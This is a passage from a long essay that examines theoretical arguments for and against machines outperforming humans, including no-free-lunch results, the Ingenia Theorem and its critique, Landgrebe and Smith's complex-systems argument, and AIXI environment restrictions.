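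Yudkowsky makes a similar point by comparing humans with octopuses. Humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, because the problem their brains solve is general enough to include places where no human had ever been. The part of the human brain that controls movement might never adapt to eight arms, but people could use the rest of their intelligence to learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

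### Room above humans

Hoel's principle implies that an agent that improves at one task gets worse at another. This is true of an agent that already makes the best possible use of its resources, but a wasteful agent can improve at both. A commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective suggested that humans may be far from the point where such trade-offs become unavoidable, since people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the no-free-lunch theorems.

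Suppose two skills compete for resources, so that an agent's scores on them can never add up to more than 100. No agent can be the best possible at both. If humans score 10 on each, an agent with scores of 50 and 50 beats them at both, and so does an agent with 80 and 20. If humans score 50 on each, their scores already add up to 100, and no agent can beat them at both. A trade-off therefore protects humans from being beaten at both skills only if they are already close to the limit.

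Humans are clearly not as good at chess as a mind can be, and there are reasons to doubt that they are elsewhere. Yudkowsky observes that evolution never produced animals with steel bones or wheels, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, but engineers build skyscrapers and cars. Evolution may have missed better designs for thinking in the same way. A machine could also give up skills that people no longer need. The reader suggested that an AI could sacrifice the ability to throw stones accurately at mammoths in order to predict the stock market. Hoel agreed that evolution did not select humans for the abilities most useful today, but replied that he was claiming only that intelligence, like fitness, has no highest peak. That is compatible with the reader's view that there may be many equally good minds far above humans.

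Chollet's 2017 essay offered some evidence that better brains would not achieve much more. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve most of its outstanding problems. But human brains are all much alike, and Yudkowsky notes that Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. He asks anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence to explain why the same argument would not show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Like chimpanzees, humans are finite, depend on their environment and have specialised brains, yet only humans build rockets.

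He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing itself and surpassed human knowledge of the game. This shows that centuries of human effort can fall far short of the boundary, but not that one system can surpass human knowledge in many subjects at once. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero beyond board games.

AI must have some limit, since no machine has infinite energy or memory. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to infer from this that AI can't be dangerous. A supernova's heat is also finite, but a fireproof suit wouldn't protect anyone from it.

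### Building specialists when they are needed

A general agent can also use specialists. A commenter on Hoel's essay suggested that an AI could change its own software to suit each task. Hoel answered that this is like strapping a corkscrew and every other tool to a sledgehammer and claiming to have one tool that does everything. A reader replied that the combined tool is impractical because it means carrying so many tools, which a computer does not have to do. An AI that has never heard of chess can write a chess program when it needs one. Similarly, a key-copying machine can cut many different keys without containing a separate machine for each.

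In the illustration with ten tasks, an agent that builds the 2 special units for each task and deletes them afterwards never needs more than 10 units at once, apart from whatever it needs for building. But building the units takes time, and the delay may be unacceptable in an emergency. The agent must also know what to build. People can write a program for chess, but nobody can write one for many other tasks, such as comforting a grieving friend.

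An agent that sometimes consults a chess program is still an agent, so it makes no difference to the comparison with humans whether the result is one mind or a team. But people can consult the same program, and with it anyone with a laptop can now beat Carlsen. To outperform humans who have good tools, a machine would have to be better at choosing, building or using tools. Yudkowsky expects this of an AI with fast, direct connections to its own software, though he gives no measurements.

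A machine would also have to compete with large groups of people, who can divide work among specialists. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. The group's skill evidently did not grow in proportion to its size. But choosing a chess move is harder to divide among people than designing an aircraft, so the game is weak evidence about how a single machine would fare against a large engineering firm.

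### Superhuman without being general

In their 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman AI as the goal of the field, under the name "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and able to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They object to calling such a system general, because it still couldn't do most conceivable tasks. They also expect progress to come from many different systems working together rather than from one design that does everything.

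LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree more about what to call such a machine than about whether it could exist. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both had also said, separately, that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis described the AI of the time as "nowhere near" that level, although The Decoder reported that he considers AGI possible within five years.

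Hoel's position also leaves room for superhuman AI. In the discussion under his essay, he distinguished merely superhuman intelligence from superintelligence, which he sees as an all-knowing genie that improves itself forever, and called only superintelligence impossible. One participant noted that an AI that works around the clock, never ages and processes a million times more information than any group of people would still be a serious threat. Such a machine might well be a superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require perfection or endless improvement.

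The adaptable AI that Goldfeder and colleagues describe differs from a superintelligence mainly in that it need not have all its skills at once. They propose to measure it by how quickly it learns new ones. If it could learn to outperform the best surgeons in five minutes, it would hardly matter to patients that it started without the skill. But people could stay ahead of it at most things for a long time if it needed five years to learn each new skill.

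## The argument that even human environments are out of reach

Some researchers accept that only the tasks people face should count, but still argue that machines will never match humans at them. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues argue that no method could learn human behaviour from data in a realistic time. The philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe argue that nobody can obtain the mathematical models a machine would need.

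### Learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) follows an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it, such as a question with an answer. A string of $n$ bits describes each situation, and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ determines how often each pair occurs. Dr Ingenia can draw flawless examples from $\mathcal{D}$ and use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Her program must fit into $K$ bits of memory. The authors assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists for her to find.

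Her target is very low. A program $A$ is good enough if

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}[A(s)\in B_s]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a person might show in situation $s$. If a person might show any of 2 behaviours out of 1,000, random guessing succeeds 0.2% of the time. The margin over random guessing, $\epsilon(n)$, can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. With $d=2$ and situations of 100 bits, a success rate of 0.21% would be enough. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

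Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the task is intractable, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem. A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. For $n=100$, a method that needs $n^2$ steps takes 10,000, while one that needs $2^n$ steps takes about $10^{30}$.

Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on an unproved assumption, which is that no fast method can solve an NP-hard problem, even if the method makes random choices. Most computer scientists believe this. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting lessons into a timetable. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP.

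### From a hard problem to Dr Ingenia's

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces $n$-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of at most $k$ bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to determine which. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this is NP-hard.

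Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could then solve the puzzle quickly:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set the memory limit $K$ to $k$.
2. Run the learning method on examples from the source to get a program.
3. Test the program on new examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If it is clearly right more than half the time, a perfect program exists. Otherwise, none does.

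The method will sometimes produce a program that noticeably beats chance if a perfect program exists, but never if none exists, because then no program of that size can do so. If the method produces a program with 51% accuracy in one run out of 100, then 500 runs will produce at least one such program with a probability above 99%, and a million test examples are enough to tell 51% from 50%. A fast learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which the assumption rules out.

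Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They say improving the system won't change this, because it will still be wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, and argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building the abilities separately, because combining them would be intractable.

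### Arbitrary behaviour and human behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. In the paper he criticises, $\mathcal{D}$ stands for human behaviour in the statement of the problem, but for any source that a fast program can sample in the proof of the theorem. The labelled strings in Hirahara's puzzle need not resemble anything people do. A method could learn human behaviour well and be useless on those strings, so it would not solve the puzzle and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only for a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", as the appendix to the criticised paper requires.

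Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs" throughout the proof. The mathematics doesn't change, so the same argument would show that no program can feasibly learn to label ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, though programs have been able to do so since 2012. It would even show that no program can feasibly learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

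If $\mathcal{D}$ can be anything, the theorem shows only that some rules are easy to compute but infeasible to learn, which Leslie Valiant had already shown in 1984 under assumptions from cryptography. For example, a clerk might answer every number with its cryptographic hash, a scrambled version that is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Guerzhoy gives such functions as examples of behaviour that may be unlearnable, but nobody has shown that they arise naturally in what people do. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and people rarely utter strings of random letters.

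The argument has the same weakness as the one from the no-free-lunch theorems. Both proofs cover far more than the environments people face, the earlier one by averaging over all problems and this one by considering the worst case. Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their idealised problem is easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. That would follow if they had only made the problem easier, but letting $\mathcal{D}$ be arbitrary makes it harder, and Guerzhoy concludes that the theorem sets no lower limit on the difficulty of the real problem.

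A defender of the argument could look for something unlearnable in human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, and someone with a pad of secret random digits can encrypt a message so that no learner could predict the result. But another person without the pad couldn't predict it either, so failing to do so would hardly show a lack of intelligence. Guerzhoy adds that people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and that a learner who sees the intermediate steps may find the task much easier. He thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" mathematically and account for learning methods whose inductive bias suits human data. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

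Van Rooij and Guest still argue against treating AI as a model of the mind. In a 2026 paper, they say that research based on AI models will never adequately substitute for understanding and replicating human thought, according to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. Even if they are right about psychology, the 2024 proof lacks a step from arbitrary behaviour to human behaviour.

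### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, every fast method fails on some instances of it (assuming, as is usual, that P ≠ NP), but a particular instance may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Suppose a host has rules such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "if Bob comes, Carol must stay away". Each rule mentions two guests, so a decision about one guest can settle others in a chain, and a computer can quickly work out whether even a very long list of rules can be satisfied. The problem becomes NP-hard if rules can mention three guests, but lists whose rules all mention two are still easy.

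The theorem also concerns how computing time grows with the size of the situation, so it doesn't establish how long any particular task would take. Van Rooij and colleagues expect the time to become astronomical for situations as complex as those people handle, but their proof doesn't establish the size at which this happens. Human lives are finite, so the situations in them have some maximum length.

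The limit on memory makes the theorem weaker still. In Hirahara's hard cases, it is easy to find a rule that predicts every label. The rule checks whether the sum of certain bits of the string is odd, and ordinary algebra is enough to work out from examples which bits to add. It is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would do the same. Writing down which bits to add takes about $n$ bits, or 125 kilobytes for strings of a million bits. With that much memory, Dr Ingenia could predict every label in the source that was meant to be too hard for her.

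If modern cryptography is secure, more memory would not make every source learnable, because there would still be rules that no program of feasible length could learn. This assumption is stronger than the one the Ingenia Theorem requires, since a code is useless if only a few of its messages are hard to break. Complexity theorists have not ruled out a world they call Heuristica, in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Hirahara notes that in such a world, any efficiently computable rule could feasibly be learned from any source that a reasonably small circuit can imitate, if the learned program is allowed to be longer than the shortest one. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a fast counterpart to Solomonoff induction under a related assumption.

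Few experts think we live in Heuristica, since encryption would not work there. But if we did, the Ingenia Theorem would still be true, and Dr Ingenia could learn anything she wanted if she had a larger memory.

### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, and again in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith argue that faster computers would not help because the necessary models cannot be obtained. As materialists, they do not suggest that minds contain anything non-physical.

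They distinguish complex systems from systems that explicit equations can describe, such as an idealised pendulum. A complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings and never reaches equilibrium. Its parts affect one another, their behaviour depends on context, and its range of possible states changes over time. A jet engine is complicated, but most of its behaviour follows known equations. A conversation is complex because each remark can change what the speakers want and what their next words will mean.

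Proponents of this argument say that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases together. In an idealised bottle of still water, each molecule spends equal time in every part, so following one molecule is as informative as photographing them all. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ.

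Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds players who started with \$100 have about \$13,150 on average. But a player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 ends up with

$$100\times(1.5\times0.6)^{50}\approx 0.52$$

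or 52 cents. A few enormously lucky players account for the high average, while almost everyone else is ruined.

From this they build an argument against artificial general intelligence:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and it has to deal with other complex systems.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic and lack the recurrent patterns that a model could capture. What happens next therefore does not come from the same distribution as the data collected so far.
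3. The guarantees of machine learning require training data and later situations to come from the same distribution. Nobody can write down adequate equations for such systems either.
4. A computer can only carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
5. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence or cope with the open-ended situations that people cope with.

The second step draws too strong a conclusion from non-ergodicity. In Peters's gamble the odds never change, so past rounds are a good guide to future ones. A program that has estimated the odds can work out that it should stake only a quarter of its wealth each time. Its wealth is then multiplied by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss, so 50 wins and 50 losses turn \$100 into about \$186. The process is still non-ergodic, but a simple model is enough to do well in it.

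Landgrebe and Smith say that this gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems. That is fair, but their argument then depends on the claim that such systems lack recurrent patterns, which non-ergodicity does not establish. Real environments do change in ways that learning systems fail to anticipate, but much about them also stays the same. In language, for example, new slang appears every year, while most words and nearly all of the grammar carry over.

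### Copying a brain and passing a test

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith comes from the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate a person's brain and would then be as intelligent as that person.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, along with everything the brain interacts with. They argue only that we can't get all this, not that brains would be uncomputable if we had it. This is a good reply to plans to copy a brain particle by particle, but it is weaker against attempts to build a machine that performs well by other means, as Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess without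 a model of his brain.

They also say that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. Kasparov's own brain can't either. If the simulation responded to surprises as well as he does, it would be as intelligent as he is.

A related objection is that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. Landgrebe and Smith reply that although a suitable network exists, training might never find it. They are right, and the lookup table that approximates AIXI has the same limitation. They add that if the right response keeps changing, there may be no fixed function to approximate. But a fixed function can take everything observed so far as its input, as an agent's policy does, so it can give different answers to the same question as circumstances change.

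The remaining objection is that AI systems already score highly on tests of reasoning and expert knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of these scores mean little. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which a model must fix real software problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith point out that models scored above 70% on this test, while comparable models scored roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released in 2025. SWE-bench Pro included private code that the models were unlikely to have seen, though Landgrebe and Smith grant that its problems are also longer and harder.

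Memorised solutions inflate scores, but some of the flaws OpenAI found lowered them, because the tests rejected programs that worked. A score of 23% on private code is also well above zero. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with truly new material will show that machines can't handle anything absent from their training data. Yet they acknowledge that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorisation. They also say that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis, since a faulty test doesn't show that a machine lacks the ability being tested.

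### Acting without an exact model

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever have a complete mathematical model of an economy, a conversation or a brain, people still run businesses and talk to each other without one. Landgrebe and Smith accept this. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability.

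Responding adequately therefore does not require an exact model, and whether humans or machines do better depends on whose approximations are more accurate. Suppose that 60% of the yes-or-no outcomes in some environment follow patterns and the rest are coin tosses. A person who knows half of the patterns and guesses the other outcomes is right 65% of the time. A machine that knows two thirds of the patterns is right 70% of the time, and even a forecaster who knew every pattern would be right only 80% of the time. Nobody can model the atmosphere exactly, but computers forecast tomorrow's weather much better than someone looking at the sky.

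Landgrebe and Smith could reply that brains do something other than approximate modelling, and that no algorithm can imitate it. But a doctor facing a new disease has decades of experience and a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. A machine could in principle also exploit whatever the new situation has in common with earlier ones. If it has nothing in common with them, neither evolution nor experience could have prepared the doctor, and she can succeed only by luck.

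A narrower version of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is harder to dismiss. They say that much of human behaviour rests on unconscious practical skills, for which nobody will ever have training data. A nurse who turns a frail patient in bed may be unable to explain how she does it, and text scraped from the internet won't contain that knowledge. This could delay machines in some kinds of work for a long time. It would be a permanent barrier only if machines could not collect the data by trying things themselves or using sensors to watch people, and their theory of complex systems does not show that machines could not do this.

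### What a general agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove that, in simple environments, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to. They also show exactly how good that model has to be.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. They also assume that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a repair or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal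 is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P}-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof extracts this estimate by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, we could ask a robot with an unreliable switch to bring about either "the switch works more than $r$ times in the next 100 tries" or "it works at most $r$ times", and see which it pursues. If it changes its choice when $r$ is around 70, it acts as if the switch works about 70% of the time. A competent agent's estimate can't be far wrong, because it would then choose the less achievable goal too often.

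If an event has a probability of 50%, an agent that handles 101-step goals with a failure rate of 10% must have a model that is accurate to within about 7.5 percentage points. For goals of 10,001 steps, the limit is about 0.75 points. Even an agent that achieves these longer goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent needs a model accurate to within about 2.2 points. If the event happens only 1% of the time, the agent with 101-step goals could be wrong by 1.5 points, and so might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

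They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Landgrebe and Smith might use the theorem to argue that general agents are impossible, since such agents need models and, in their view, complex systems can't be modelled. But the theorem requires only approximate probabilities, and it compares the agent with the best possible one, so pure chance doesn't count against the agent. Richens and colleagues also stress that the limit applies to "any agent, natural or artificial". If people reliably achieve long and varied goals in an environment where the theorem's assumptions hold, their behaviour must contain a good enough model of that environment,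 which shows that such a model can be learned. If they don't, a machine could surpass them without such a model.

The theorem implies that no training method can produce an agent that reliably achieves long, varied goals without also giving it accurate knowledge of how its environment works. Richens and colleagues expect such knowledge to be extremely hard to acquire in the real world. An agent without it has to learn while it acts, at a speed limited by how quickly the environment responds. If a drug's effects take five years to appear, an agent that cannot predict them must wait five years to find out, however intelligent it is.

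## Which environments count as realistic, and which results survive the restriction

Several impossibility results depend on environments that no person will ever face, such as one that gives a permanent reward for resigning at chess on the first move. It seems reasonable to leave these out when we compare humans with machines, but we then need a rule for which environments to keep. Researchers have proposed rules that exclude very different sets of environments.

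### Finite, forgiving and fast environments

Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe contains no more than $10^{90}$ bits, which would make it a finite-state machine. He therefore considers finite-state environments more realistic than ones that need a Turing machine's unlimited memory.

This rule removes infinitely many environments but keeps nearly all the troublesome ones. The choice between two identical doors takes only a few states, and so does a simple buddy environment, which rewards one policy's choice and punishes all others. An environment that defeats a particular deterministic agent for 1,000 rounds needs only about 1,000 states, one for each action it has to punish. The no-free-lunch tie can also remain, as Hibbard's own version of it shows.

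Another rule requires that an agent can get from any situation to any other, which removes irreversible mistakes. The two doors then cause little trouble, because an agent that finds nothing behind the left door can go back and try the right one. Hibbard's tie can disappear too, because it depends on never returning to a state.

This rule does not also make dominance possible. It excludes the permanent punishments that buddy environments use, but a long temporary punishment works just as well against an agent that cares less about later rewards. Suppose each round's reward counts 1% less than the previous round's. The next 69 rounds then count for slightly more than all later rounds together. An environment could give 69 rounds of full reward for one action, 69 rounds of nothing for any other, and then start again. An agent that takes the favoured action comes out ahead whatever happens afterwards.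 Every policy therefore still has an environment that protects it from being dominated.

Leike and Hutter cannot guarantee that AIXI succeeds in every environment without traps, even when it can observe which state it is in, unless they make further assumptions about the reference machine. Excluding environments with traps also rules out surgery, flying and much else that people care about.

A rule based on speed would keep only environments that a computer can simulate quickly. Genewein and colleagues mention a related "speed prior", which restricts AIXI's hypotheses to make the agent computable, but they say the resulting agents are still impractical. The rule would keep the two doors, the simple buddy environments and the environment that defeats any given fast agent, because all of these are quick to simulate. It might even remove parts of the real world. Genewein and colleagues list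 the weather, living organisms and economies as systems that a computer may be unable to simulate precisely enough to replace experiments in real time.

These rules restrict how an environment works, so they don't exclude environments that nobody cares about. For example, a machine that rewards early resignation at chess can be finite, run fast and let an agent recover from its mistakes.

### Weighting goals and solutions

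The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly universal and partly specialised. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, therefore separates the environment from the goal. Without its details about timing, his formula is

$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^\pi_{\mu,g}$$

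Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of an environment, $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of the goal $g$ in that environment, and $V^\pi_{\mu,g}$ is how well the agent achieves that goal there. In a kitchen, cooking dinner might have a high weight and sorting the spoons by mass a very low one. Separating the weights of environments from the weights of goals is useful because two people can agree about how a kitchen works but disagree about what is worth doing in it. Goertzel doesn't specify either set of weights, so anyone who uses the formula has to choose them.

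*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes a second version, which divides success by the resources the agent uses. A machine that scores 0.8 with four units of resources gets 0.2, while a person who scores 0.5 with one unit gets 0.5. A machine could therefore beat people at every task and still have a lower score on this measure. The difference in efficiency affects the cost of running the machine, but not whether it outperforms people at a task.

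Goertzel also measures an agent's breadth by how evenly its success is spread across situations. An agent that does equally well in four equally weighted situations has a breadth of 2 bits, and one that succeeds in only one has 0. An agent that scores 0.1 in all four also has 2 bits, so breadth is not the same as ability. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, likewise notes that an agent that fails at everything is as general as one that succeeds at everything.

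Hernández-Orallo also describes policy-general intelligence, which weights tasks by their solutions. It gives equal weight to all solutions of the same difficulty and then combines a range of difficulties. Suppose waiting solves 1,000 tasks and another solution of the same difficulty solves only one. An agent that always waits scores 99.9% if each task counts equally, but 50% if each solution does. With solutions weighted this way, some agents can be better than others in general, and an agent needs a variety of skills to score well. But people value some solutions more than others of the same difficulty. For example, they would rather have a cure for malaria than the answer to an equally hard crossword.

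Genewein and colleagues suggest the most direct restriction, which is to count only tasks of "current and future human interest". These include tasks nobody can do yet, such as predicting the exact time of an earthquake. The phrase is vague, and nobody knows what people will care about in a century, but the restriction fits the question of whether machines could outperform humans at tasks that matter to humans.

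### Hard and soft restrictions

Genewein and colleagues distinguish hard and soft versions of such a restriction. A hard restriction removes all other environments from the class, while a soft one keeps them but gives them less weight. They warn that a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

The two-door example shows why. Suppose AIXI's weights favour the right door by 70% to 30%, so it goes right. If we count only the environment where the left door is good, AIXI gets no reward and an agent that always goes left gets all of it. AIXI's guarantee applies to the average over both environments, so it doesn't cover this one alone. Genewein and colleagues say that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may similarly beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. As the set becomes broader, AIXI eventually wins, provided it has seen the same training data.

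Losing these guarantees is not evidence against superintelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the intelligence score for any class of environments and any weights, and shows that an agent that maximises expected reward under those weights scores highest. A smaller class therefore has its own ideal agent, and a machine can outperform humans without being ideal.

With a soft restriction, we could instead change the weights to 90% for the left door and 10% for the right. An AIXI with these weights goes left and has the same kind of guarantee as before. Genewein and colleagues describe changing the reference machine as a soft restriction. A soft restriction can be almost as severe as a hard one. For example, Hibbard constructs a reference machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces a chosen environment, while the program for any other environment begins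 with a long row of zeros. With eleven zeros, the chosen environment has a weight of 50% and all the others together have less than 0.1%.

The two kinds of restriction still differ in what an agent can learn. If an agent gives an environment zero probability, no evidence can raise it, but an agent that starts at one in a million can recover quickly. Suppose the one-in-a-million hypothesis predicts every observation correctly, while the agent's other hypotheses treat each observation as a coin toss. After 20 observations the odds are about even, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. An agent should therefore be wary of hard restrictions in its own beliefs, even if we score it only on human tasks.

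A soft restriction keeps the buddy environments, however small their weights become, so no policy dominates any other. One policy can dominate another only under a hard restriction.

Removing an environment means assuming that it will never matter, and lowering its weight means deciding by how much. As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it. The people who choose the sources then also choose the weights, perhaps without noticing. For example, choosing internet text gives more weight to arguments about films than to descriptions of how to turn a frail patient in bed, because arguments about films are much more common there.

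### What survives

The table shows what happens to the main results when we apply each restriction as a hard one.

| Result | Finite-state | No permanent traps | Quick to simulate | Human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents tie on average | Holds with equal weights and no repeated states | Can lapse even with equal weights | Can hold with equal weights | Lapses unless weights are nearly uniform |
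| No policy dominates another | Holds | Holds if later rewards count less | Holds | Lapses if no task rewards arbitrary behaviour |
| Some environment defeats each agent | Holds for any fixed number of rounds | Holds | Holds | Holds where opponents can predict the agent |
| No agent can choose well between identical doors | Holds | Lapses | Holds | Holds for blind, irreversible choices |
| Rankings depend on the weights | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds unless one agent dominates |
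| Finite resources force trade-offs | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The arguments from finite resources hold under every restriction because they are about the agent's limits, such as a machine's memory, which stay the same whichever environments we count as realistic. Restricting the environments can still make the trade-offs less severe, because human tasks probably have more in common than tasks picked at random.

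The diagonal argument survives in part because some human environments contain opponents who try to predict the agent. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match. A player who can run a copy of a predictable opponent wins every round. The opponent can prevent this by choosing at random, but then it wins only half the time. Similarly, if a fund always buys the same shares at the end of the month, other traders can buy them first and sell them to the fund at a higher price.

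Such opponents need enough information and computing power to predict the agent. In a contest between a person and a much faster machine, the machine is more likely to predict the person than the other way round. But Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems can be copied exactly, memories included. Someone who stole a copy could practise against it as often as they liked, which nobody can do with a person.

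AIXI has a problem with opponents like itself because it considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable. Genewein and colleagues report that researchers extended the theory in 2025 to agents that can reason about one another.

### Copying a person and improving on her

Once a hard restriction has removed arbitrary punishments, we can show how a machine could dominate a person. Suppose each environment in the class is a single task. The machine behaves exactly as she would in every task except one recognisable kind, such as long multiplication, for which it uses a better method. Call her policy $h$ and the machine's policy $m$. For every environment $\mu$ in the class:

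- If the task is not multiplication, both do the same thing, so $V_\mu^m = V_\mu^h$.
- If it is multiplication, the machine does at least as well, so $V_\mu^m \ge V_\mu^h$, and in at least one such task it does better.

The machine therefore dominates her. The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* similarly argues that someone with a bigger budget can collect specialised algorithms into one large program. A commenter replies that no program can contain prepared answers for every possible game. The machine here, however, needs a better method for only one kind of task.

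The proof is short because its conditions are demanding. The machine has to match the person at every other task in the class, from writing a letter of condolence to lifting a patient, so it also needs a body as capable as hers. If her behaviour is computable, a suitable program exists, but nobody knows how to write it. A nearly perfect copy is not enough, because a machine that does worse by 0.001 at a single task no longer dominates her, though its average may still be higher.

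The machine must also recognise when to use its better method, which is easy for multiplication but can be hard for other skills. A chess program that takes over whenever it sees a board would do badly at a game between a mother and her six-year-old, where the aim is for the child to enjoy himself.

The improvement must not make the machine worse at other tasks. If the machine pauses to check whether each task is multiplication, it may be too slow to catch a falling glass. The new method has to use additional memory and energy, or memory and energy the machine was wasting, rather than what its other skills need.

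Finally, the class must not contain tasks that reward being human. For example, a motorcycle can't win a marathon, and some people will confess only to a human priest. Such tasks resemble buddy environments, except that they exist in the real world. One of them is enough to prevent dominance, but not superintelligence, which allows exceptions.

Even if every condition holds, the machine's lead may be tiny. Suppose the person scores 0.6 at multiplication and the machine scores 1.0. If multiplication has 1% of the total weight, the machine leads by only 0.004. Similar improvements in fifty kinds of task would raise the lead to 0.2, as long as they did not interfere with one another. A machine that improves on one person may still lose to many others. To dominate everyone, it would have to start from the best human performance at each task. The argument shows that a machine could dominate people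 on a realistic class of tasks without contradicting the theorems, but not that anyone can build one or that it would be far ahead.

### Whether human tasks favour humans

A class of environments based on human interests is biased towards humans. It would be a poor test for Legg and Hutter's purpose, which was to measure the intelligence of arbitrary machines, including ones very different from people. But if we want to know whether machines could outperform people at what people care about, the bias only makes the test harder for machines, so a win by a machine would be more convincing.

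Restricting the comparison to realistic environments would be circular if people changed which environments count to suit the result. If they stopped counting a task as soon as a machine mastered it, humans would stay ahead by definition. A fair comparison requires fixing the tasks and their weights before anyone sees the scores.

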